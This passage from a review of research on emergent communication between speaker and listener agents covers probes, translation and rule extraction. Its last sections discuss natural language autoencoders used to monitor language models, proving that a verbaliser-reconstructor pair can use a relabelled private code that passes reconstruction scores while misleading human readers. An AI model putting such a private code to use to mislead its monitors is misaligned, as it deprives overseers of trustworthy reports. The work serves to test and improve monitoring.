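| Same head on image features | No | No | No, but human captions as a reference |
| Scores on images outside the probe's training set | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
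| Repetition | Ten seeds, three new listeners per speaker | Ten seeds | One speaker, with eight drawings per message for 1,000 images |

The gaps matter less when researchers only rank speakers on the same test, since the speakers share a floor and a ceiling. Chaabouni and colleagues mostly use their scores this way, to compare speakers trained with different numbers of candidates. The gaps matter more for claims about content, such as Vital and colleagues' conclusion that the messages hold no particular information about class.

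The missing comparisons would take little compute. An untrained speaker needs only one pass over the images to produce its messages, and the other comparisons need new listeners but no new speakers.

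## Which training conditions make messages carry more than the game needs?

Scores without a floor or ceiling can still rank speakers on the same test, so they can show which kinds of training lead to more informative messages. The table gives the results for faces, the only pictures used in all four tests. The arrows show how a score changes when one training condition changes. The last two rows use speakers trained with 1,024 candidates.

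| Change in the speaker's training | Face found among 4,096 | Person named | Attributes correct | Drawing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 → 1,024 candidates (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 56% → 84% | 16% → 44% | 87% → 90% | 2448 → 2351 |
| 16 → 1,024 candidates (Vital and colleagues, supervised) | 18% → 44% | under 0.5% → about 1% | 85% → 86% | 6094 → 5814 |
| Supervised → reinforcement-trained listener (Vital and colleagues) | 44% → 62% | about 1% → about 1% | 86% → 85% | 5814 → 5671 |
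| No symbols lost → half lost (Vital and colleagues, reinforcement) | 62% → 60% | about 1% → under 0.5% | 85% → 85% | 5671 → 5659 |

More candidates improve all four scores. The listener's training has a large effect on the discrimination test but little effect on the others. Losing symbols during training changes almost nothing when the new listeners receive complete messages.

### More candidates and harder distractors

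Suppose a speaker that sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common groups learns to sort them into 2,000. By the equal-groups formula, its win rate would rise from 99.3% to 99.6% with 16 candidates, and from 63% to 78% with 1,024. The gain is about 40 times as large in the harder game, and a speaker that learns only from wins and losses can hardly detect a gain of 0.4 points. So it makes sense that Vital and colleagues' supervised pairs stopped at about 940 groups when trained on ImageNet with 16 candidates.

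Speakers therefore need most of the extra information to win the harder game. But they do sometimes send more than their game requires. In *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained speaker-listener pairs on 10,000 artificial objects, each with four properties that take ten values. In a game with two candidates, sorting the objects into 40 equally common groups, with one message for each group, would be enough to win almost 99% of rounds, but the speakers used more than 2,000 different messages. The researchers can't explain this redundancy.

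They also tested how well a code transfers to games of other sizes. They trained speakers in games with 2 to 10,000 candidates, froze the speakers, and trained new listeners to play games of other sizes. The new listeners learned from 90% of the objects and their messages and were scored on the remaining 10%. Whatever the size of the new game, the best codes came from games with 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 candidates. Codes from games with 7,500 or 10,000 did worse.

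Guo and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects. A larger candidate set is more likely to include something very similar to the target, which requires a finer description, but it also changes less from round to round. If every round shows all 10,000 objects, the speaker always faces the same distractors and needs to encode only what separates the target from them. To isolate the effects, the researchers repeated the experiment with candidate sets that stayed the same throughout training. Transfer improved steadily with the number of candidates, but each code transferred worse than its counterpart from a game with changing sets.

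The decline at the largest candidate sets probably doesn't affect the image games. A set of 1,024 faces is 0.6% of the training collection, so the distractors are almost entirely new each time. Guo and colleagues recommend more than 1,000 candidates for large collections, which is about the number in Chaabouni and colleagues' hardest game.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distractors similar to the target produce richer messages than random ones, as they should if they call for finer descriptions. Both games used MS-COCO images with nine distractors per round. In one game the distractors were random, and in the other they all showed the same category as the target, such as other giraffes. The same-category game was harder, with 71% of rounds won against 80%, but its messages used fewer of the available symbols (56%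 against 68%) and had slightly lower entropy (6.8 against 7.8). The entropy difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so the safest reading is that similar distractors didn't produce richer messages here.

Levy and colleagues also trained a system to translate the messages into English without any paired examples. The translations overlapped most with human captions when the target and distractors all came from different categories. The overlap score (BLEU, out of 100) was 9.2 for this game, 7.4 for the same-category game and 6.9 for random distractors, possibly because naming the main object, as captions do, often helps in the different-category game. It isn't always enough to win, because many photographs show several kinds of object. For example, a photograph chosen for its zebra may also include a giraffe.

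A frozen speaker can't add detail to its messages after training, whatever game it was trained on. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, trained speakers on pictures of one object and found that accuracy fell when they tested them on pictures of two. Accuracy also fell on ImageNet when the distractors came from the target's own class. Letting the speaker revise its message before sending it improved accuracy. The speaker learns the game by playing both roles, so it has a component for interpreting messages, which it uses to check whether a draft singles out the target. This check requires access to the distractors, which the speakers in the four tests don't have.

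### The listener's training and lost symbols

On ImageNet, replacing the supervised listener with one trained with reinforcement learning raised the discrimination score by 30 points and left the class score unchanged.

Vital and colleagues attribute the 30-point gain to the second part of the reinforcement-trained listener's loss, which trains it to predict its own reward. The scoring rule may also contribute. That listener multiplies the message's numbers by the candidate's and adds up the products, so its score has no upper limit. The supervised listener uses a cosine, which can't exceed 1 and, as the discrimination section showed, limits how far the loss can fall. Nobody has varied the scoring rule alone, so the gain may not come from reinforcement learning itself.

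A pair's robustness to lost symbols can depend heavily on its listener. Vital and colleagues hid half of the symbols and had the original ImageNet pairs choose among 4,096 candidates. Pairs that had trained with complete messages won 6% of rounds, and pairs that had trained with half of the symbols missing won 68%. When new listeners trained on incomplete messages from both groups of speakers, they found 36% and 41% of targets, respectively. The original gap is therefore not strong evidence that the second group's messages are much more redundant.

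The incomplete messages of the first group held far more information than their original listeners could use, because those listeners had never encountered a missing symbol. Training with lost symbols makes the messages somewhat more redundant, but much of the 62-point gap in the game comes from the listener's practice. The tests differ because the new listeners also faced noisy pictures, and that noise may hide part of the difference between the speakers.

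The extra redundancy barely helps with other tasks. With half of the symbols hidden, new listeners named the correct ImageNet class 7% of the time when the speaker had trained without symbol loss and 8% when it had trained with it. On faces, the attribute score was 85% for both groups of speakers, and the drawing losses differed by less than the variation between runs.

### Populations and imitation

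A speaker with only one partner can adapt to that partner's quirks. In a population, each speaker has to make sense to many listeners, so its messages should become more general. Linguists have similar expectations about people. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reports that researchers have long assumed that population size shapes languages.

Chaabouni and colleagues trained populations of 10 or 50 speakers and as many listeners, re-pairing them at random at every step. Training ten pairs takes about ten times as much computation as training one, so they compared populations with both the average pair and the best of ten separate pairs, chosen on validation images. In some populations, the most successful of a few randomly chosen speakers also acted as a teacher at regular intervals, and the others learned to imitate its messages. In another variant,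 the researchers reset a single pair's listener to random weights every 51,000 steps, as in Li and Bowling's experiment.

The table gives the share of rounds won among 1,024 new pictures and the percentage by which accuracy fell when the researchers added noise to the pictures.

| Training | Faces, rounds won | Faces, fall under noise | ImageNet, rounds won | ImageNet, fall under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
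| One pair, average | 89.0 | 37.9 | 96.1 | 18.9 |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.7 | 35.8 | 97.6 | 27.8 |
| 10 pairs | 91.1 | 37.6 | 95.8 | 14.6 |
| 50 pairs | 90.7 | 38.9 | 95.3 | 15.2 |
| 10 pairs with imitation | 91.8 | 35.5 | 96.8 | 13.5 |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8 | 32.7 | 96.7 | 12.9 |
| One pair, listener restarted | 92.2 | 18.3 | not reported | not reported |

Training ordinary populations of speaker-listener pairs did not consistently improve results. Populations of fifty pairs did slightly worse than populations of ten on both collections, and the best single pair matched or beat the population of fifty. In the discrimination test on faces, new listeners did better with messages from populations than from single pairs, but ten pairs were better than fifty. On ImageNet, populations had no consistent advantage.

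Imitation improved scores on the discrimination test for both collections, but new listeners were best at naming people when they used messages from populations trained without it. On ImageNet, messages from all the populations conveyed class about equally well. Imitation spreads the messages of whichever speaker wins most often, so it makes sense that it mainly strengthens what the game rewards.

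The best single ImageNet pair is an extreme case of this. It gave the worst class scores and lost the most accuracy under noise, and Chaabouni and colleagues suspect that it over-specialised. A code that relies on tiny differences between the encoder's numbers would produce all of these results. However, this is a single pair that the researchers selected for its win rate, and the best pair on faces did not show the same weakness.

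Restarting the listener raised the single pair's win rate on faces by three points and halved how much it dropped under noise. The new listeners' learning curves were nearly the same with and without restarts, both for finding the face and for naming the person. Li and Bowling had found that restarts made codes easier to learn, but their game had only 32 objects.

### What the objective rewards

The conditions so far all keep the candidate game, in which the speaker's only aim is to make the target identifiable. Ben Zion and colleagues work out what this aim implies when the listener is the best possible one. That listener rules out every candidate whose message would have been different and guesses among the rest. If B is the number of distractors that share the target's message, the speaker's loss is

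Σₘ P(m) · E[log(1 + B)]

where P(m) is how often the speaker sends message m. With d candidates drawn at random, B depends only on d and P(m). The loss therefore depends on how common each message is and not on which pictures share it. A speaker that uses all its messages equally often reaches the best possible loss, even if it assigned them to pictures at random.

In the reconstruction game, as shown earlier, the loss with the best possible listener is the average variance among pictures that share a message. To reduce it, the speaker has to give the same message to similar pictures.

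The four two-pixel pictures from the reconstruction section show the difference. One speaker conveys whether the hair is light, and another conveys whether the hair and background match. Each uses two messages equally often, so both win 75% of rounds with one random distractor. In the reconstruction game, the first speaker's loss is 9 and the second's is 25.

Ben Zion and colleagues trained both kinds of pair on pictures of coloured shapes and on handwritten digits, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They measured the variance among pictures with the same message, then measured it again after shuffling which pictures got which message.

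| Pictures | Training game | Variance below the shuffled code | Rounds won among 41 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 48% | 32% |
| Shapes | Candidates | 18% | 62% |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 64% | 88% |
| Digits | Candidates | 31% | 79% |

Speakers from the candidate game still grouped similar pictures more than expected by chance. The proof shows that a code with arbitrary groups can be optimal, not that training will find one, and networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. In theory, these speakers should also use as many messages as possible, but on the digits they used about 400, against about 2,500 for the reconstruction speakers.

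The reconstruction speakers' messages identified the digit almost perfectly, although training used no labels, while the candidate game's messages were much less accurate. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) likewise finds that codes from reconstruction games transfer better to other games than codes from candidate games. The advantage is limited because squared pixel error is a crude measure of meaning. A smile changes few pixels, so conveying it does little to reduce the error.

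Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, compared a game with a single target picture to two games where the speaker has to describe a set of pictures. In the set game, the speaker sees ten different pictures that fit a concept, such as red triangles, and ten that don't, and the listener has to sort the same twenty pictures. In the concept game, the listener gets different pictures of the same concept. They measured agreement between messages and concepts with mutual information, adjusted so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

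| Game | Shapes, unseen concepts sorted correctly | Shapes, agreement | Birds, unseen concepts sorted correctly | Birds, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Set | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

The games with the lowest accuracy produced the messages that matched the concepts best. Low agreement doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the single-target messages, because the measure also falls when a speaker uses many messages for one concept, as these speakers did. But the single-target pairs did poorly when Mu and Goodman tested them on set and concept games without further training. Training new listeners on the frozen speakers' messages would be a fairer test, since the original listeners had never had to sort a set.

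Messages in these games don't carry more than the game needs either. The game requires the concept because the researchers use it to choose the targets. Labels therefore affect training through the choice of pictures, even though no network receives them.

Showing the two players different pictures can have a similar effect. Feng, An and Lu (2023), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, used drawings of two objects arranged, for example, one above the other. Players who saw the same drawing as each other during training couldn't generalise to a test in which their drawings differed in size, position and rotation, but players whose drawings already differed during training won almost 80% of test rounds with 20 candidates.

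A pretrained encoder gave worse results in this game. Feng and colleagues suggest that it already encoded drawings with the same content almost identically, which removed the pressure on the speaker to convey that content. The same could apply to Chaabouni and colleagues' frozen encoder, though nobody has tested it there.

In *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, Rodríguez Luna and Hupkes (2020) varied the position, brightness and frequency of objects and added a penalty that favours economical messages. Using probes, they found that the resulting messages focused more on high-level concepts.

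### Do probe scores predict generalisation?

Chaabouni and colleagues propose their tests as a replacement for topographic similarity. On faces, all four scores correlate above 0.90 with the win rate on new pictures. Topographic similarity correlates with that win rate at only 0.09 on ImageNet and 0.08 on faces, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

The speakers in this comparison trained with different numbers of candidates, and more candidates raise both the win rate and the probe scores. Based on the published averages and standard errors, and assuming each standard error reflects ten runs, the number of candidates accounts for about 85% of the variance in win rate on faces and 91% of the variance in discrimination score. Even if win rate and discrimination score were unrelated among speakers that trained with the same number of candidates, their correlation across all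 forty speakers would be about 0.88. For identities and attributes, it would be about 0.86.

For reconstruction, the same calculation gives only about 0.6, so a correlation above 0.90 across individual speakers would require an almost perfect match within each group. A correlation that high would be easy to get from the four group averages, since any score that improves with the number of candidates correlates strongly with the win rate across only four points.

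The discrimination test would predict the win rate even without this problem, because it is the same game with a new listener and more candidates. The other three tests are better evidence in principle, but Vital and colleagues' results on them are less encouraging. Attribute scores stayed at 85% or 86% while win rates ranged from 30% to 97%.

Even the discrimination test can rank speakers differently from the game. On ImageNet, Vital and colleagues' supervised pairs that trained with 1,024 candidates won 88% of rounds with 4,096 candidates, and their reinforcement-trained pairs that trained with 64 won 79%. But new listeners found only 58% of targets from the supervised pairs' messages, compared with 64% from the reinforcement-trained pairs' messages. Noise in the test probably explains part of this reversal. Chaabouni and colleagues' own data include two more exceptions. Their best ImageNet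 pair had poor class scores, and restarting the listeners raised the win rate but left the probe scores unchanged.

The near-zero correlation for topographic similarity partly reflects the same design. On faces, topographic similarity hardly changes with the number of candidates (0.32, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.30), but most of the variation in win rate comes from the number of candidates. Even if topographic similarity perfectly tracked the win rate among speakers with the same number of candidates, its overall correlation could not exceed about 0.4. Correlating the scores separately within each group of ten speakers would compare both kinds of measure more fairly.

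Chaabouni and colleagues suggest other reasons why topographic similarity might fail on photographs. The messages may describe features that nobody has labelled, the chosen distance measures may not suit natural images, and speakers with many possible messages to choose from may send different ones for similar pictures.

In other experiments, topographic similarity did vary with training conditions. Feng and colleagues' pairs had higher topographic similarity when the speaker and listener saw different drawings, and the pairs trained this way also generalised best. In Ben Zion and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, topographic similarity was 0.34 for the reconstruction speakers and 0.09 for the candidate-game speakers, although the reconstruction speakers won only half as many rounds as the candidate-game speakers.

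## Does information a probe can extract count as information the agents use or people can read?

A probe can extract information from a speaker's messages that the original listener ignores and that no person could find. Suppose a new listener learns to tell from the messages whether the person in a picture wears glasses. People might take this as evidence that the messages encode this information, that the original listener uses it, or that people can read it, but each claim needs its own test.

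| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the messages carry the information | Train a new listener on the messages | It beats the floor on new images |
| Use: the original listener acts on the information | Change the part of the message that carries it | The listener's choices change to match |
| Readability: a person can get the information from the message | Give a reader the message and any available dictionary or translation | The reader can tell true statements about the picture from false ones |

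Information must be present in the messages for agents to use it or people to read it, but its presence doesn't guarantee either. Use and readability are also independent of each other. A listener can win with brightness comparisons that mean nothing to a person. A speaker could also end every message about glasses with the same symbol, which a person would quickly learn even if the listener had never learned to act on it.

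### Does the listener act on the information?

In 2019, Ryan Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which the payoff depends on both agents' actions, and let them exchange messages. In some cases an agent's message gave information about its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Anyone who analysed only the messages would have counted this as communication.

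In a referential game with 1,024 candidates, the listener must use the message to win more than about 0.1% of rounds, but it need not use everything in the message. For example, the class information that the speaker passes on from the encoder may never affect the listener's choices.

To test how much the agents rely on the symbols, Vital and colleagues hid zero to five of the ten symbols from the original listener, averaging over ten choices of which ones to hide. With 4,096 ImageNet candidates, pairs trained by reinforcement learning on complete messages won 97% of rounds with nothing hidden and about 75% with one symbol hidden. Pairs trained with half of the symbols missing still won about 75% with five hidden.

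The drop from 97% to 75% is larger than expected from losing one symbol's share of the information. By the equal-groups formula, it corresponds to a fall from about 67,000 groups of pictures to about 6,800, a loss of 3.3 bits. If the ten symbols divided the original 16 bits evenly and without overlap, hiding one would remove 1.6 bits. The listener had never received the "unknown" marker in training, so the marker probably disrupts how its LSTM processes the other nine symbols.

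Hiding a symbol shows that the listener's choice depends on that position, but it exaggerates how much information the position carries and doesn't show what the listener got from the symbol. To test whether a listener uses glasses, a researcher could replace the symbols that most affect the probe's answer about glasses with others the listener knows, then check whether the listener ranks candidates with glasses lower. None of the three main studies reports such an experiment. Mihai and Hare's rankings are a rough version of it for class, and they suggest that listeners that learned to process images from scratch made little use of class.

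### What the speaker's layers encode and its messages omit

Researchers can also probe the speaker's internal layers, but that tests something different. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents from scratch on computer-generated pictures, each showing a single object that varied in colour, shape and position. They then trained linear classifiers on the speaker's representation of the picture, from which it produces the message.

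In two of their four games, the object appeared at a different place in the listener's picture, so its position did not help in finding the target. In the last game, the researchers also made all colours and shapes equally common. The last three columns give the probes' accuracy, and the last row gives the guessing rates the researchers report.

| Game | Different messages | Rounds won, new pictures | Position | Shape | Colour |
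|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 distractors | 1,068 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 24.7% |
| 1 distractor | 13 | 93.4% | 88.6% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| 1 distractor, different positions | 8 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 43.5% | 65.8% |
| 1 distractor, different positions, balanced | 5 | 89.9% | 89.4% | 47.1% | 82.0% |
| Guessing | | | 20% | 20% | 12% |

In the balanced game, each of the speaker's five messages corresponded to one of the five object colours. Distinguishing five colours uses the full capacity of five messages, so the messages carried no information about position. Yet a linear probe predicted position from the speaker's representation with 89.4% accuracy. A researcher who probed only that representation might wrongly conclude that the speaker communicates position.

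In the same row, the linear probe underestimates the colour information in the representation. The speaker computes its message from this representation, so if the messages identify the colour perfectly, the representation must too. But the probe got only 82.0% of colours right.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared the probes with guessing but not with an untrained speaker, so these scores don't show that the game taught the speaker to represent position. They also found that small changes to the game could completely change what the messages described while hardly affecting the win rate.

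### Translating messages into English

The most direct way to make the messages readable is to translate them. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a translator on 50,000 pairs, each a speaker's message about a photograph and a human caption of the same photograph. They limited training to two passes through the data so that codes closer to English would score higher. They scored the translations with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a translation and a caption share in the same order.

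The translation score was meant to predict, with little computation, how useful a code is outside its game. A language model that first trained on a speaker's messages later learned human languages better from limited text. Across 200 saved versions of speakers, the translation score correlated with this benefit at 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew, compared with 0.67 and 0.74 for the win rate and almost zero for topographic similarity. The 200 versions came from only 20 training runs, so they are not 200 independent observations.

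The benefit doesn't show that the messages have readable content, because pretraining on strings of balanced brackets, which describe nothing, also helped. A translator trained on pairs is a probe whose output is English. Its success shows that the messages carry information about what the captions describe. People can read the output, but they rely on the translator's 50,000 training examples to do so.

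Levy and colleagues trained their translation system without such pairs. They started from a pretrained language model and trained it on the messages and a separate collection of captions. In one part of the training, called back-translation, the system translated a message or caption into the other code and learned to recover the original from the translation.

The system's BLEU scores were all above 6 for trained speakers' messages, compared with 0.07 for untrained speakers' messages. The same method scored 5.65 when translating Chinese captions into English, but it had far fewer Chinese captions to learn from, so the messages may not be easier to translate than Chinese.

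The translations do less well when compared with the photographs. CLIP's similarity between text and picture was 0.29 for human captions, 0.15 for translations of untrained speakers' messages, and between 0.176 and 0.191 for translations of trained speakers' messages. Training therefore closed only 18% to 29% of the gap between the untrained speakers' score and the human captions' score.

Levy and colleagues report that the translations usually capture the main theme but sometimes end with something absent from the picture, such as "and a mouse". They suspect that the system pads its output because it learned from captions of similar length. A person who reads only the English can't tell which details came from the message. Image generators cause the same problem in the reconstruction test.

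Two other results limit what a person could learn from these translations. More than 93% of the test messages had also occurred in training, so the translator may have largely memorized translations of whole messages. Scores for individual pictures didn't correlate between training runs, even in the same game, which suggests that each run produces its own code and needs its own translator.

The researchers propose checking faithfulness by translating messages into English and back, then testing whether the original listener still succeeds. This would show whether the English preserves what the listener uses, but not whether it is true, since a system that always swapped "dog" and "cat" when translating into English and swapped them back when translating the English into messages would still pass. For the same reason, the system can't learn from back-translation which word belongs to which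 message. It has to learn that from other regularities, such as how often things appear together in captions. Omoto and Taniguchi's caption translator, which did learn from pairs, also depended heavily on information available from the captions alone.

### Extracting units and rules

A researcher can try to compile a dictionary of the parts of messages instead of translating whole messages. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, do this with an algorithm called CSAR, for "count, select, ablate, repeat". Its input is a collection of messages, each with a set of labels for what it describes. CSAR counts how often every string of symbols occurs with every combination of labels, and selects the pair with the highest mutual information. It then removes that pair wherever both parts occur together and repeats the process on what is left, so that it doesn't match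 the same symbols to labels twice.

CSAR, applied to one of Mu and Goodman's games with pictures of shapes, produced entries such as 32 for "circle", 7 7 for "not blue" and 6 12 6 12 for "green or yellow". Many units were longer than one symbol, so a method such as Concept-Best-Matching, which treats each symbol as a word, would miss them.

The algorithm also measures how many forms a code has for one meaning. In the single-target game, this was 2.99 bits, equivalent to about eight equally common forms per meaning. In the concept game, it was 1.04 bits, or about two forms. Someone learning the single-target code would have to memorise about four times as many words for each meaning.

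Because the true units of an emergent code are unknown, Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial codes they designed and on human language. It recovered the units of the artificial codes better than the alternatives they tried. On human captions paired with labels for the objects in the picture, it matched "cat" with cat and "skier" with person and skis, but further down its list it matched "bride" with dining table and tie. The algorithm detects what occurs together, which isn't always what a word means. An English speaker can see that the "bride" match is wrong, but nobody could spot this kind of mistake by looking at an emergent code.

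Another algorithm looks for rules that hold without exception. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) groups messages by a property of the picture and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same across all groups, since these can't distinguish anything.

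ASRD was applied to populations of ten speakers and ten listeners trained on drawings of two shapes in one of four spatial relations. With one way of processing the image features, seven of the ten message positions always held the same symbol. The other three followed rules about the shapes, none of which concerned the spatial relation. If all three held symbol 10, the two shapes were different and both were filled in, but the message didn't indicate which was which.

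ASRD found no rule for the relation, but this is limited evidence that the messages don't encode it. The algorithm misses any rule with exceptions, unless the exceptions occur only in the rare messages that the researchers removed beforehand, and a probe on the three varying positions might still recover some information about the relation. However, the listeners won only 24% of rounds in this set-up, which would be consistent with the information being missing.

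On photographs of people, animals and round objects, the listeners won 94% to 95% of rounds, but the rules were much less helpful to a person. For one speaker, the entire varying part of the message stood for a single property, such as skateboarding, and no smaller part had a meaning of its own. Vanderplaetse and colleagues call this behaviour holistic, and a person would have to learn such a code one message at a time.

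### When the messages are already in English

Denamganaï's October 2026 paper tests whether speakers' messages are readable just because they are in English. It uses natural language autoencoders, which researchers use to monitor language models. A verbaliser network writes an English explanation of an activation, the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer and one point in a text. A reconstructor network then turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation resembles the original.

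The verbaliser and reconstructor play the reconstruction variant of a referential game, with the verbaliser as speaker and the reconstructor as listener. A person monitoring the model plays a different game, in which they read the explanation and have to decide which of several accounts of the model is true.

The proof that a reconstruction score can't certify readability is short. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as one that swaps "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere. Replace V with a verbaliser that applies σ to everything it writes, and R with a reconstructor that undoes σ before it starts. The new pair computes

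(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The relabelling cancels out, so the new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as the old one did, and every score based on them stays the same. But a person who takes the new explanations literally will believe that a conversation about trademarks was about copyright.

Denamganaï also proves that a reader's score on the relabelled explanations equals the score that a reader who mentally applied the same relabelling would get on the original ones. Readability therefore depends on the match between the code and the reader's interpretation, not on the code alone. The proof doesn't rule out a correlation between reconstruction and readability in the systems that training produces.

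The experiment tested two language models, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. In one, an adventure about shifting reality became one about time travel. Automated readers stood in for people and had to rank the true account above the false ones.

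Readers can spot some false accounts without relevant evidence, so each reader also took the test with evidence from the wrong conversation. The gains below are improvements over that baseline score, as a fraction of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score.

When the false options were accounts of other conversations, readers could tell which conversation an explanation described, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The table shows the Qwen results for the altered accounts. In the last column, the true account is reworded so that a reader can't succeed by matching its wording.

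| Reader | Evidence | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Transcript of the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | Explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The pair's own reconstructor | Explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The language model's gain from explanations was about 25% for Gemma. The near-perfect result with transcripts shows that the task is solvable. But that result was so high partly because the researcher kept only rivals that another language model had rejected after reading the transcript.

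The proof suggests that the failure could come from a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor. The experiment largely rules this out for Qwen. A reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, gained 18.1% from the same explanations, about as much as Qwen's own reconstructor. For Gemma, the pair's own reconstructor had a 12-point advantage with the original wording, but it still failed to separate true accounts from false ones reliably. Most of the detail that distinguishes the accounts seems to be missing from the explanations, or at least hard for any of these readers to extract.

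A further test concerned the model's own processing. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the accounts differed on whether the hint had caused the answer. Qwen's answers to the same questions without the hint showed which account was correct. A linear probe could recover the hint's influence from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%. As with the position of the objects in Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the information was present in a layer of the network but did not reach the message.

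### What carries over to image games

The proof applies to any test with a listener that learns the code. If a speaker swapped symbols 3 and 7 throughout, new listeners would do equally well on all four tests, so no score on those tests can show that a person would interpret the symbols correctly. However, the reconstructor in the proof has the key to the relabelling, whereas a new listener has to learn the code from examples. Li and Bowling's shuffled codes show that a thorough scramble can slow that learning.

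Readers are less likely to misread a string such as 7 3 3 18 at first, because it has no obvious meaning. The risk rises once a translator or dictionary attaches English words to the symbols.

The percentages from the language-model experiment don't carry over to the candidate game. Natural language autoencoders train without distractors, while speakers in the candidate game have to separate the target from random pictures. Random pictures rarely look much like the target, though, and Omoto and Taniguchi's pair of agents also did much worse when the distractors did. It is also easier to check whether a message is true when it describes an image, because anyone can look at the picture, whereas nobody can look up what a language model intended.

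The method would transfer well. A reader would see the translation of a message and choose between a true caption and copies with one detail changed, such as a hat in place of glasses. The reader's accuracy when given translations of other pictures' messages would serve as the baseline. Yao and colleagues and Levy and colleagues scored translations mainly by their overlap with captions, which gives a translation credit for the general scene even when it gets the detail wrong.
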